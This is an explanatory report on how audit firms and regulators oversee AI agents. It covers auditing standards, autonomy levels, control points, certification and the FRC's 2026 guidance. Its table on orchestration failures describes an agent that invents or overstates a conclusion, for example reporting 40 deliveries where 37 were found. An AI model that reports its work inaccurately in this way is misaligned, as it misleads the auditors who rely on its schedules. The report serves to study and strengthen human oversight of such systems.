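# Human oversight of AI agents in auditing and other professional services

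## Audits, AI agents and the meaning of human oversight

An audit is an independent examination of a company's financial statements. Management prepares the statements, and an outside auditor gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. Accounting firms have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over several steps with some freedom to choose how. Law firms, consultancies and banks are doing the same with their own work. Regulators and firms still want a named person to direct the work, review it and answer for it, and they often call that person the "human in the loop". The phrase covers several jobs, which different people may hold. Distinguishing these jobs requires knowing how an audit runs and what agents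 do that earlier software did not.

### How an audit runs

Suppose a firm audits a manufacturer with 40,000 expense entries for the year. An engagement partner, who is responsible for the audit and its report, leads a team of managers and junior staff. The firm decides whether to accept the client, sets an overall strategy, determines materiality, holds a team discussion, and then identifies and assesses the risks. These early steps follow the order in the *Guide to Using ISAs Vol II 4th edition*, a handbook from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC).

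IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2023), the Irish regulator's text of an international standard, treats a misstatement as material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or together with others, to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Materiality depends on the nature of the error as well as its size. For example, an error in reporting a small payment to a director's relative may be material even if recording a larger freight bill in the wrong account is not.

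The risk assessment determines how much testing the team does. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. Textbooks often write it as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is how prone an item is to misstatement before any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it. If the team puts inherent risk at 80 per cent and control risk at 50 per cent, and will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent, detection risk can be no higher than 12.5 per cent. The inputs are judgements, but the calculation shows why the auditor must test more when the client's controls are weak.

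To check the expense entries, junior staff typically draw a sample, obtain the invoice behind each entry, and compare the supplier, amount, date and accounting period. They ask the client about any discrepancies. Their notes and evidence form the working papers, which a manager reviews, often sending some back with questions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US, requires in *AS 1215* that the papers show that the team did the work, who performed it, who reviewed it and when. Each record of who performed or reviewed the work is a sign-off, by which a named person takes responsibility for that work.

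Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the partner must supervise the team, evaluate whether it has dealt properly with significant findings, and determine that sufficient evidence supports the judgements behind the report. The partner does not match the invoices again. In the UK the partner then signs the opinion in his or her own name on the firm's behalf, while in the US the firm signs it and names the partner in a separate filing. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw.

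Throughout the audit, the team must exercise what the standards call professional scepticism, meaning a questioning mind and a critical assessment of the evidence. An audit still gives only reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. IAASA attributes this to inherent limitations that leave most audit evidence persuasive rather than conclusive. For example, the team looks at only a sample of the 40,000 entries, an invoice in the file may be forged, and an allowance for unpaid debts depends on what customers do next year. According to an older text of the same standard, in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, a material misstatement that surfaces later does not by itself prove that the auditor failed, but the limits of auditing do not excuse an auditor who settles for weak evidence.

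Human auditors were never held to a standard of zero error, which is directly relevant to how AI tools should be judged. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), leaves a firm's tolerance for errors in an AI tool to professional judgement, noting that audits provide reasonable and not absolute assurance.

### From chatbot to orchestration agent

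Matching expense entries to invoices is a dull task with a fairly clear right answer, and several kinds of software can do it.

A junior auditor using a chatbot uploads an invoice, pastes in the ledger entry and asks whether the two match. The language model behind the chatbot, a system that generates text in response to a written prompt, answers and then does nothing more until the auditor types again.

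A fixed workflow removes the need for typing because programmers set the order of the steps in advance. The software opens each invoice, a language model extracts the supplier, date and amount, and a rule compares them with the ledger. The software then lists any mismatches. If an invoice is missing, the software adds the ledger entry to the list and moves to the next one.

An agent starts from a goal, such as establishing whether invoices support a set of ledger entries. When one invoice is missing, the agent may search the purchase orders, find a single invoice that covers three deliveries, add up the three corresponding ledger entries and record that the total matches the invoice. For another entry it may take a different route. In *Building effective agents*, published by the AI developer Anthropic, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish agents, in which the model directs its own steps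 and use of tools, from workflows, which follow predefined code paths. They describe most agents as language models using tools in a loop. The model uses the result of each action to choose the next, until the task is complete or the system reaches a limit such as a maximum number of rounds. They warn that this freedom costs more and lets errors compound. In the invoice check, for example, the agent would carry an early wrong match into every later step.

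An orchestration agent chooses, starts and coordinates other agents. For all 40,000 entries, it might assign one agent to collect invoices, another to compare them and a third to investigate exceptions, and then combine the results into one schedule. A manager who opens that schedule sees the result of a chain of instructions between agents, including many instructions that no person wrote.

Actual products don't fit neatly into these categories. The FRC describes a hypothetical contract-review tool that extracts signs of risk, scores each contract and refers doubtful points to a person. The FRC finds some agentic behaviour in this tool, but only within a workflow that people designed. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, also notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. A buyer can therefore learn little from the word "agent" about how much a product may do alone.

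### Four degrees of authority

Engineers have graded automation for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, and gives the levels of driving automation as a later example. A shorter scale is enough for professional work. Han's *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) distinguishes four degrees of authority for financial agents, which also apply easily to the expense entries.

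| Degree | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Finds an invoice on request and extracts its details | Compares it with the entry, reaches the conclusion and records it |
| Recommend | Compares the two and proposes "agrees" or "exception", with reasons | Examines the evidence, decides, and records the decision |
| Act with approval | Drafts a query to the client about a missing invoice, then waits | Authorises, changes or refuses the query before it goes out |
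| Act autonomously | Sends the query, records the reply and moves to the next entry | Sets limits beforehand, monitors the work and can stop it |

The same language model could be used in every row of the table. Han gives the example of a credit agent. If the agent only summarises an applicant's file, a human reviewer still makes the lending decision. But if it is allowed to refuse the loan, the bank needs far better records of what the agent did, because it must later be able to explain and reconstruct the refusal.

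Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent can run at a low level of autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action. Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To find an agent's level, they propose running it on a task with no human help, then adding help round by round until it reaches a chosen accuracy. An audit firm could use such a test to decide how much checking a task needs, though Feng and colleagues only sketch the test and report no results.

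A person has the last word whether an AI agent can "recommend" or "act with approval", but saying yes involves quite different work in each case. An auditor who receives a recommendation still has to write the conclusion into the working papers, while one who approves an action may only have to click. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping" but leave the question open. *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk even at the lowest level of one autonomy scale, so limiting autonomy does not eliminate it. The underlying problem is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

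An AI agent's degree of authority is set task by task, and a single audit contains hundreds of tasks. In the same audit, an agent might extract invoice amounts autonomously, recommend which exceptions deserve attention, and need approval before it writes to the client. The degree of authority can also change from one item to the next. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes a public-sector system that sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. At first an expert could confirm every dispatch. As the sorting grew more accurate, the designers dropped that step, and the system now sends only its low-confidence items to an expert. The paper doesn't give the error rate that justified the change, which is the number an audit firm would most want to see. The term "autonomous audit" hides all these choices and suggests that the firm has also delegated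 the audit opinion.

### Autonomy and agency

An AI agent's autonomy is how little a person intervenes in its work, while its agency is what it is able to change. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent whose only tool is a calculator. If it runs in the background all day without supervision, it has high autonomy but low agency, because it can do almost nothing except arithmetic. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

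Safin and Balta divide agency into five levels. At the first level, a model reasons only over text that someone supplies. At the second it uses safe local tools, and at the third it has read-only access to outside sources. The fourth level covers changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, and the fifth covers changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. They insist that a manager's approval does not make an action like a payment any easier to reverse.

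Feng and colleagues treat autonomy and agency as properties that a designer can set independently. Safin and Balta agree that the two are distinct, but argue that in regulated work a designer must consider them together. They say that the less often a person is there to correct mistakes, the less the system should be able to change. One of their remedies is to have the agent write to a draft, which a person or a later step then commits to the official record. The argument is sensible, but it rests on reasoning and two worked examples, and they call their diagram of the trade-off qualitative.

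It also needs an adjustment for auditing, where much of the harm comes from people relying on wrong output, and restricting the agent's access does not prevent that. Safin and Balta regard a read-only agent as fairly safe at high autonomy because it cannot alter any record. But such an agent could wrongly report that 900 entries in the manufacturer's ledger agree with their invoices. The audit team may then rely on that report, skip further testing and give the wrong opinion.

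### What the human in the loop does

The FRC defines a human in the loop as a person who directs, authorises or reviews an AI system's actions or outputs while the system is running. The law and the auditing standards add a fourth job, answering for the result. Human oversight is the broad term for all human direction, authorisation, review and monitoring of an AI system.

A mistake in setting an agent's goal can survive careful checking of its output. If an auditor asks an agent to match suppliers and amounts but forgets to specify the accounting period, the agent may match them all correctly and still include January's invoices in December's expenses. A reviewer who checks the list of matches against the instruction will not find the error.

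Control points are defined moments when an agent must stop for a person to inspect, authorise or redirect it. In the FRC's examples, the agent stops when an intermediate result is ready, when it is about to take a certain action, or after a set amount of time. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, where the agent always stops at the same step, from escalation, where it alerts a person when its confidence is low. Escalation saves a great deal of human time, but it depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty. An agent that misreads an invoice with full confidence will not stop or alert the auditor to the entry.

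Output review means checking the finished product, here the schedule of matched entries. The reviewer needs to know the client well enough to notice what is missing, and needs to look at some of the invoices. Automation bias makes it tempting to only read the schedule. If a manager is recorded as having "reviewed" the schedule, others cannot tell whether the manager did more than read it unless the working papers describe what the manager did.

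A person can be responsible for the result without any contact with the software. A junior may have written the instruction, a senior colleague may have approved the queries to the client, and a manager may have reviewed the schedule, while the engagement partner may never have seen the agent run. The partner still has to judge whether the work done by the staff and the agent supports the opinion, and remains responsible for the report if it does not.

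## What auditing standards and the US audit regulator require

Most of the duties of an auditor who uses an AI agent come from standards written for teams of people, before agents existed. Many countries, including the UK and Ireland, use or adapt the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, writes its own, and both sets cover the same four duties.

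| Duty | International standard | US standard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise the team's work | ISA 220 (Revised) | AS 1201 |
| Obtain enough good evidence | ISA 500 | AS 1105 |
| Record the work | ISA 230 | AS 1215 |
| Manage quality across the firm | ISQM 1 | QC 1000, from 15 December 2026 |

### Direction, supervision and review

ISA 220 (Revised) applies to audits of accounting periods that began on or after 15 December 2022. It makes the engagement partner responsible for directing and supervising the team and reviewing its work. In the check of 40,000 expense entries, directing includes telling the junior what counts as a match, supervising includes dealing with problems as they come up, and reviewing includes deciding whether the results support the conclusion. The partner must personally review the papers on significant matters and judgements, but can leave most of the rest to experienced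 colleagues.

AS 1201, the US counterpart, dates from 2010. It requires supervisors to evaluate whether staff performed and documented the work, whether they achieved the purpose of each procedure, and whether the results support the conclusions. The extent of supervision should be "commensurate with the risks of material misstatement". It also depends on the company's size and complexity, the task, and each team member's knowledge, skill and ability. For example, a new recruit valuing a complex loan needs closer supervision than an experienced senior checking the rent.

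Neither standard treats software as a member of the team. ISA 220 (Revised) defines the team as partners, staff and other individuals who perform audit procedures, and classifies software as a technological resource. If a junior gives the invoice check to an agent, the manager formally supervises the junior, who is responsible for using the agent properly. This arrangement works for a chatbot, because the junior reads every answer, but much less well for an orchestration agent, because the junior may never have seen the instructions passed between agents and so cannot explain them to the manager.

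The IAASB foresaw part of the problem. Its explanatory material to ISA 220 (Revised) lists automation bias among the biases that can impair an auditor's judgement.

### Evidence and records

Both sets of standards require "sufficient appropriate" evidence. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. An agent that compares all 40,000 entries with their invoices, rather than the sample a junior would have compared, greatly increases the quantity, but forged invoices may still match the entries perfectly. George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, raised this danger in a November 2025 speech, *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*. He quoted an executive at the expense-software company SAP Concur who tells customers "Do not trust your eyes" when discussing receipts made with image generators.

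In August 2026, the IAASB proposed revisions to its rules on audit evidence. According to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), the revisions would redefine audit evidence for digital records and strengthen the requirements on the relevance and reliability of information. They would not create separate rules for AI. The consultation runs until 15 December 2026, according to Accounting Today's *IAASB proposes to revise audit standards for new tech risks*.

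Audit records must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. When a junior auditor checks invoices, a list of them and a note of the exceptions may be enough. An agent's work needs a fuller record because a language model can give different answers to the same request, so a second run may not reproduce the first. It makes sense for the team to keep the instruction, the version of the agent, the documents the agent used and a note of what a person then checked.

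### The firm's duties

A manager on one audit cannot establish whether an agent reads invoices reliably in general, so this is the firm's responsibility. Under ISQM 1, in force since 15 December 2022, a firm must set objectives for the quality of its work, identify and respond to the risks to those objectives, and monitor the results. According to the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), the British version requires firms to obtain or develop, maintain and use appropriate technology, and to document how they have addressed the risk of failing to do so.

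In late 2025 the IAASB held eight meetings around the world, with 243 participants, on how firms apply these standards to AI. Its report, *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026), describes firms that use tiered certification, in which internal testing and approval vary with the tool. These firms also test tools repeatedly and have procedures for escalating anomalous behaviour. Adoption varies significantly between firms. Participants thought the existing standards were a sound foundation, but said that firms struggle to judge whether a tool is fit for purpose and to supervise work that staff do with it.

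The US equivalent, QC 1000, has taken longer to arrive. The PCAOB adopted it in May 2024, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, approved it that September. It was originally due to take effect on 15 December 2025, with firms' first evaluations of their own systems to follow in September 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025) notice of its postponement. The PCAOB proposed amendments in June 2026 and adopted them in September. The SEC approved them on 2 November, Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*. The postponed effective date stayed at 15 December 2026, according to Prickett (2026) in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*.

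None of the nine changes that the PCAOB listed in September is specific to AI, but two could affect how firms deal with an agent's mistakes. One applies to firms that have several safeguards against the same risk. If one safeguard fails, the firm can take the others into account when it decides whether the failure is a deficiency. A firm that tested an agent poorly before release could therefore point to its managers' review of the output, but this is a good defence only if the managers catch the errors.

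Under the other change, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit must look for similar ones in its other audits only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. This is reasonable for human error, since a tired junior's mistake on one audit is little evidence of mistakes on others. But an agent that misreads credit notes on one audit will probably misread them on every audit where teams use it, so a firm would be unwise to do only the minimum when an agent made the error.

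### The PCAOB's position since 2024

In July 2024 the PCAOB's staff published a *Staff Update on Outreach Activities*, based on conversations with several companies and with audit firms, most of them large. The firms mainly used generative AI for administration and research, such as drafting memos and searching their own accounting guidance. Some did not allow it in audit procedures because they worried about confidentiality and unreliable output. Those investing in the tools considered human involvement essential. Some said that the team member who uses a tool remains responsible for the results, and that supervisors should review AI-assisted work as diligently as any other work.

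These were the firms' own policies, and the staff reported them without making them rules. They also predate the large firms' audit agents. "The same level of diligence" is a sensible policy for a memo that a chatbot drafted and an auditor rewrote, but it is little help to a manager with 40,000 matches that nobody on the team has looked at.

On 5 November 2025 three PCAOB board members spoke to the PCAOB's Standards and Emerging Issues Advisory Group, which includes investors, auditors, preparers of accounts and academics. The law firm King & Spalding wrote in a summary for clients, *PCAOB SEIAG Meeting Highlights* (2025), that the speakers emphasised a "human-in-the-lead" model and reaffirmed due care, scepticism, independence and accountability as "non-negotiable principles".

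In remarks published by the PCAOB, Botic noted that there are questions about how to keep "a human-in-the-loop or possibly more appropriately, a human-in-the-lead", but he did not define the second term or propose a model. He called critical thinking and professional scepticism "non-negotiable". Later, when discussing AI's influence over judgements that people used to make, he cited four principles from a law firm and called them "critical". Kara Stein, in remarks the PCAOB also published, used neither "human-in-the-loop" nor "human-in-the-lead". She asked the group she was addressing how auditors should approach the risks and opportunities of AI, and set out no principles.

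The third speaker, Christina Ho, devoted her speech, *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), to the danger that unclear rules would hold back useful technology. King & Spalding also attributed that concern to all three speakers. Each speaker said the views were personal. The four principles are already duties of auditors, so a reader of the summary would get the law roughly right, but could easily mistake "human-in-the-lead" for a regulatory requirement.

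Two of the three have since left the board. On 30 January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the accounting firm EY, as chairman and appointed three other new members, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). Botic handed over the chair in February and remained a member.

At its first open meeting, the new PCAOB board asked for public comment on its strategic priorities. Botic invited views on updating the auditing standards for AI, and Logothetis planned a formal process for the PCAOB to advise on complex or novel auditing issues, as Mondaq reported in *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*.

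Dozens of letters had arrived by mid-May. *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that auditors asked for regular guidance on AI, so that firms and inspectors would apply the rules consistently. The Texas Society of CPAs suggested a "rapid response" group. The audit firm RSM wanted inspectors to focus more on whether auditors used sound judgement in critical areas, and less on "documentation formalities". RSM's request is reasonable for work that people did, because an inspector can ask them about it afterwards, but when an AI agent did the work, the documentation may be the only way to find out whether anyone supervised it.

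When the PCAOB adopted the QC 1000 amendments in September, it described them as a foundation for inspections that focus on firms' quality control. That focus is still a proposed goal. Under it, inspectors would presumably pay more attention to how a firm approves and monitors an agent, and less to the schedules the agent produced on a particular audit.

### The accountability argument

Professional bodies agree that using AI does not reduce an accountant's responsibility. This is a core principle of the *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026) from CCAB, a group of UK accountancy bodies. CCAB disclosed that it had used AI tools to prepare the draft and accepted full responsibility for the content. The accountancy body ACCA notes in *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* that the FRC's guidance on AI agents does not change the human auditor's accountability. Participants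 at the IAASB's meetings called human-in-the-loop oversight "non-negotiable" even as systems become more autonomous.

The reasoning behind these statements can be set out in four lines:

1. A named person must answer for the audit opinion.
2. A person can properly answer only for work that he or she has adequately supervised.
3. An agent did some of the work behind the opinion.
4. So that person must adequately supervise the agent's work.

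The first premise comes from law and professional rules. A regulator can fine a partner or bar them from practice, but an AI agent has no licence to revoke. The firm, and perhaps the software's developer, may also be held responsible, but the partner is still responsible.

Regulators do hold partners responsible for work they failed to supervise, so the second premise is false if it is about who can be punished. It makes more sense if it means that a partner who has no good reason to trust the work has no basis for the opinion and should not sign it.

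But a partner might have good reason to rely on an agent because a manager rechecked some of the matches, because the firm certified the agent, or because a second system tests it. In the last two cases, somebody still has to judge whether the certification or the second system is any good, and that person may work in a central technology team and never see the client's accounts. So the argument shows that people must have adequate grounds for relying on an agent, but not who those people must be or how many of the agent's outputs they must look at.

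AS 1201 ties supervision to risk, and the standards do not require a supervisor to check every output. A partner who had to repeat all the juniors' work could not delegate anything. Proportionate supervision can still mean checking everything in a small, risky area. For example, a manager might let an agent match thousands of freight bills with light review but personally examine all twelve payments to a director's relatives.

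Tax practice in the US is stricter. In June 2026 guidance, the Internal Revenue Service's Office of Professional Responsibility told practitioners to treat all AI output as a draft and review it thoroughly before it goes to a client or the tax authority, according to Mondaq's *IRS Office Of Professional Responsibility Issues Introductory Guidelines On Artificial Intelligence Use*. One likely reason is that a tax adviser's product goes directly to the client or the tax authority, while most of an agent's output in an audit is intermediate work supporting a single opinion.

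The assurance a partial check gives depends on how many items are checked and how many errors are found. Suppose a manager examines a random sample of 300 of the agent's 40,000 matches and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The manager can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, but almost 400 matches could still be wrong. Whether that many errors would matter depends on the sums of money involved.

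The errors may also cluster. If the agent misreads all 100 invoices from one foreign supplier and gets everything else right, a random sample of 300 will miss all of them about 47 per cent of the time. A manager who knows the client might check foreign suppliers' invoices first, so a risk-based check can be better than a random one of the same size. But the manager has to know where this agent tends to fail, and AS 1201 contains no method for finding that out.

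### Whether the standards need to change

Ho has made the fullest case that they do. In her November 2025 speech, she argued that firms unsure how inspectors will treat AI may go back to manual methods that work less well but feel safer, which she called "a regulatory failure". She wanted principles-based guidance on validating models, documenting their use and controlling quality. She also wanted inspectors trained to assess AI procedures fairly, and a faster standard-setting process in which firms try out a draft before the board adopts it. A week later, in Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025), she said the PCAOB had fallen behind.

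Ho's *Building Tomorrow's Audit* gives an example of the PCAOB's slowness. A working group of ten outside specialists gave the PCAOB its recommendations on technology in May 2024, but the PCAOB didn't publish them until September 2025, by which time agentic systems had advanced rapidly. One of the recommendations, which Ho described in *AI and the Pursuit of Audit Quality*, was that the PCAOB consider guidance to help firms manage the risks of AI.

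The wording of the international standards also causes confusion. The IAASB has heard that auditors do not know what the term "automated tools and techniques" covers. Its *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2026) gives the example of whether an ordinary Excel calculation counts.

A more basic problem is that AS 1201's instruction to consider the knowledge, skill and ability of each team member is hard to apply to an AI agent. A manager can judge a junior from training, earlier work and a few questions. If the junior handles a difficult invoice well, the manager can expect competent work on the easy ones. That inference is much less safe with a language model, which may solve a hard case and fail at a simple one. A software update can also change the model's behaviour between two audits. The firm therefore needs to measure the agent's error rate on the task in question, for the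 version in use. The standards do not prevent this, but AS 1201 does not specify what rate would justify lighter review.

There is less evidence for Ho's prediction that unclear rules will drive firms back to manual work. In 2024 firms told the PCAOB's staff that they did not then see the standards as an obstacle to generative AI, although most were using it only for administration and research. In November 2026 KPMG (2026) announced a US rollout of audit agents and described the auditor's role in the traditional terms of "direction, supervision, and review". Smaller firms may be more cautious. The staff found that they lagged behind the global networks, but this does not show that the rules were the cause.

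Ho now has a commercial interest in the question. The Daily Upside interviewed her in November 2026 (*Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*) as chief assurance officer of Oath CPAs, an audit firm built around AI. She says Oath charges 25 per cent less than traditional firms. "We want to do machine checking machine," she said, with a person still accountable. Her biggest concerns about this are invented output and automation bias. At Oath, the engagement partner still signs the opinion and must be a certified public accountant.

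Her argument for clearer rules is therefore stronger than any argument for looser ones. AS 1201 already allows a manager to check less where the risk is low, and a firm with good data on its agent could do so today. But firms lack agreement on which data are good enough, and a rule that merely permitted less checking would not solve that problem.

The IAASB has chosen to clarify the existing framework through a series of four guides, which add no new requirements and which it can update faster than standards. Its *Technology Quality Management Workstream* sets out the working hypothesis that the framework can manage the new risks if firms get more support. An expert group that includes people from the PCAOB, the FRC and the large audit firms advises the IAASB. The first guide, published in November 2026, covers basic concepts and risk assessment. Guide 3, on how audit teams should use and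 oversee AI tools, is due in April or May 2027, according to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*. Because the guides are non-authoritative, a firm that follows them will still have to satisfy its own regulator that its supervision was adequate.

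## The UK audit regulator's 2026 guidance on AI agents

UK audit firms already have some of the help that the IAASB has scheduled for 2027. On 30 March 2026 the FRC published guidance on how firms can use generative and agentic AI tools without damaging audit quality. In its press release, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC called this the first such guidance from any audit regulator. Its earlier guidance, from June 2025, dealt mainly with how firms should document AI tools.

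Neither document is binding. In 2025 the FRC called its material "not prescriptive" and said it would assess firms only against the existing auditing and quality management standards. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the FRC's 2026 guidance also created no new auditing standards and only explained how the existing ones apply to AI. A firm could therefore reject every suggestion in the guidance as long as its audits met the standards.

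Rejecting the guidance would carry some risk. The FRC says it has codified good practice and laid a foundation for its future work. In *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Kingsley Napley, a law firm that advises accountants under investigation, recommends that audit firms compare their practices with the guidance. If an audit went wrong, a firm that had ignored the guidance would probably have to explain that decision.

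According to the FRC's factsheet, the working group that developed the guidance included representatives of eight audit firms. Their involvement makes the guidance practical, but firms therefore helped write the advice on how much they should check. The guidance sets no minimum for a tool's accuracy or for the amount of human review.

### The risks to audit quality

The FRC starts with deficient output, the risk that the tool produces something wrong. A language model may invent information, leave something out, distort its meaning, reason badly or contradict itself. Errors can also come from the documents the tool uses or from the auditor's instruction. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor has a tool assess a company's controls one by one and then combine the results. If the auditor doesn't tell the tool to look for weaknesses that several controls share, the overall assessment may be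 too favourable, even though each assessment is correct.

Misuse of output is the risk that an auditor draws the wrong conclusion from a correct result. For example, a tool might search a set of contracts for leases and summarise the ones it finds. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of everything in the contracts may not look for other obligations, such as a promise to pay compensation, that the company should have set money aside for.

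The FRC's last category is non-compliant methodology, in which the tool works and staff follow the firm's instructions, but those instructions allow an audit that does not meet the standards. For example, a tool may cover every transaction where a junior would have examined a sample, but provide weaker evidence about each one. The FRC accepts that firms may have no way to compare the two kinds of evidence numerically. It allows the new procedure to be less persuasive than the old one, provided the firm does not overstate what the new one proves. A manager who reviews the output is unlikely to notice this problem, because there may be nothing wrong with the output.

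### How an orchestrating model can fail

The FRC pays special attention to the language model that coordinates an agentic system, because the other parts of the system act on what it produces. The FRC says this model can have up to four responsibilities and describes a way each can go wrong. The table uses the example of an audit team that asks an orchestration agent to check whether a manufacturer recorded its December sales in the right year. The failures follow the FRC's list, but the effects are invented.

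| Responsibility | Failure | Effect on the check of December sales |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the goal | The model omits part of it | The agents look for January deliveries recorded in December, but not for December deliveries recorded in January |
| Design the work | The model reasons badly | The plan compares invoice dates with ledger dates, which come from the same billing system and agree even when the goods left late |
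| Combine the results | The model invents or overstates a conclusion | One agent finds 37 of 40 delivery notes, but the final schedule shows 40 deliveries in December |
| Manage repeated rounds of work | The model's version of the goal drifts | "Sales above £10,000" becomes "large sales", and later rounds skip everything below £100,000 |

Drift happens because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. During a long task the system compresses earlier text to make room, and the original instruction may change a little each time.

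A firm can give the model only some of the four responsibilities. If the task is the same on every audit, programmers can write the plan and have the model carry it out. The FRC says more autonomy often makes the system more flexible but may bring more risk.

A small error can also become a large one as one component passes its work to the next, which the FRC calls amplification. For example, one agent might misread the delivery terms of a single sale, and the next might apply those terms to all 600 sales to the same customer. Information can also become distorted even when every component does its job properly. Suppose one agent reports that goods "probably left in December, but the delivery note is unsigned". A second agent shortens this to "left in December, note unsigned", and a third shortens it to "left in December", which leaves out the doubt altogether. The FRC is also concerned about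 the interface between components. For example, one agent may write 03/12 to mean 12 March, and the next may read it as 3 December.

Long chains of agents are risky because errors accumulate. If five agents handle an item in turn, each gets it right 98 per cent of the time, and nobody corrects errors, the chance that the final result is right is 0.98 to the power of five, or about 90 per cent. With ten agents it is about 82 per cent. This calculation is only a rough guide, because it assumes that errors are independent and never cancel out. But it supports the FRC's advice to remove unnecessary steps and to check the work early, before later steps build on a mistake.

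### How the four safeguards trade off

The FRC groups the ways to reduce deficient output under four headings: system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight.

Good design can prevent many errors. Developers can split a complex task so that the model does one thing at a time, give it a calculator for arithmetic, and have ordinary software reject any output that lacks a source or falls outside a plausible range. They can also have a language model criticise the output. The FRC thinks this works best with a different model from the one that did the work. It also thinks, though it cites no tests, that a model can usefully review its own work if the prompt gives it different priorities.

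Staff education covers when to use a tool, how to instruct it and where it tends to fail. A firm can go further and require auditors to use prompts that specialists wrote and tested. The FRC recommends considering stricter rules like this when, for example, a trial shows that teams use the tool inconsistently, or when reviewers cannot reliably spot its errors.

The FRC uses "review" for checking the final output and "oversight" for what people do at control points while an agent is working. A reviewer may need to form an independent view. For example, an auditor checking an AI-generated list of risks might draw up their own list, ideally before looking at the tool's.

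Control points also add a risk, because an auditor who does not understand the task may approve a bad plan. Where to put them is a matter of judgement, which certification results can inform. In the check of December sales, a stop after the agent has written its plan would be quick and useful, because an auditor could see from half a page that the agents were going to compare two dates from the same billing system. A stop at the end would come after the agents had done all the work, and the finished schedule might look convincing.

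The guidance's central idea is that a firm may do less under one heading if it does more under another. The FRC says lighter review may be appropriate if a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it. But if auditors write their own prompts, a central team's tests are a weaker guide to how the tool will perform, and auditors may have to review more. *FRC's AI Guidance for Audit, Explained*, by the audit software company DataSnipper, reports that Ramana McConnon, the FRC's head of assurance technology, told a conference that a firm planning very thorough review can probably tolerate more errors in testing, and vice versa.

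Suppose an AI tool gets 2 per cent of items wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 0.4 per cent of all items remain wrong. A better tool that gets 0.5 per cent wrong would leave the same number of errors even if reviewers caught only 20 per cent of them. On these figures, a firm that improved its tool this much could cut its review drastically without leaving more errors.

To make this trade, however, a firm needs to know both the tool's error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch. Certification can provide an estimate of the first. To measure the second, a firm has to do something like plant errors and count how many reviewers find, and the FRC does not ask for this. The two rates may also not be independent, since automation bias may make reviewers check less carefully when they know a tool has passed its tests. The FRC's principle is sound, but a firm that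 knows only its tool's error rate cannot work out how much review it can safely drop.

### Certification and limited deployment

A firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so the same language model might pass for summarising minutes and fail for valuing loans. Audit firms usually cannot examine a model's training data and often cannot inspect how bought-in components work, so they have to rely more on testing the output. The FRC suggests testing with ordinary and unusual cases, a wide variety of clients, and cases that target known weaknesses such as overconfidence. It does not expect perfect results. The acceptable number of errors depends on how serious they are, how the auditors will use the output and how much of it they will review.

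The FRC lists several reasons to certify a tool again, including a material update, a new use, observed problems, a change in the standards, or the passage of time. If a supplier changes its model without giving the new version a number, the FRC's 2025 guidance asks the firm to document how it makes sure that the tool remains suitable.

The FRC's earlier *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms certified their automated tools. Most recertified a tool only when it changed, and usually relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice the change. Two firms asked these people to confirm each year whether anything significant had changed. One firm required recertification at least every three years. The FRC welcomed this rule as a backstop for stable tools, but three years is a long time for a language model, which a developer may replace within months.

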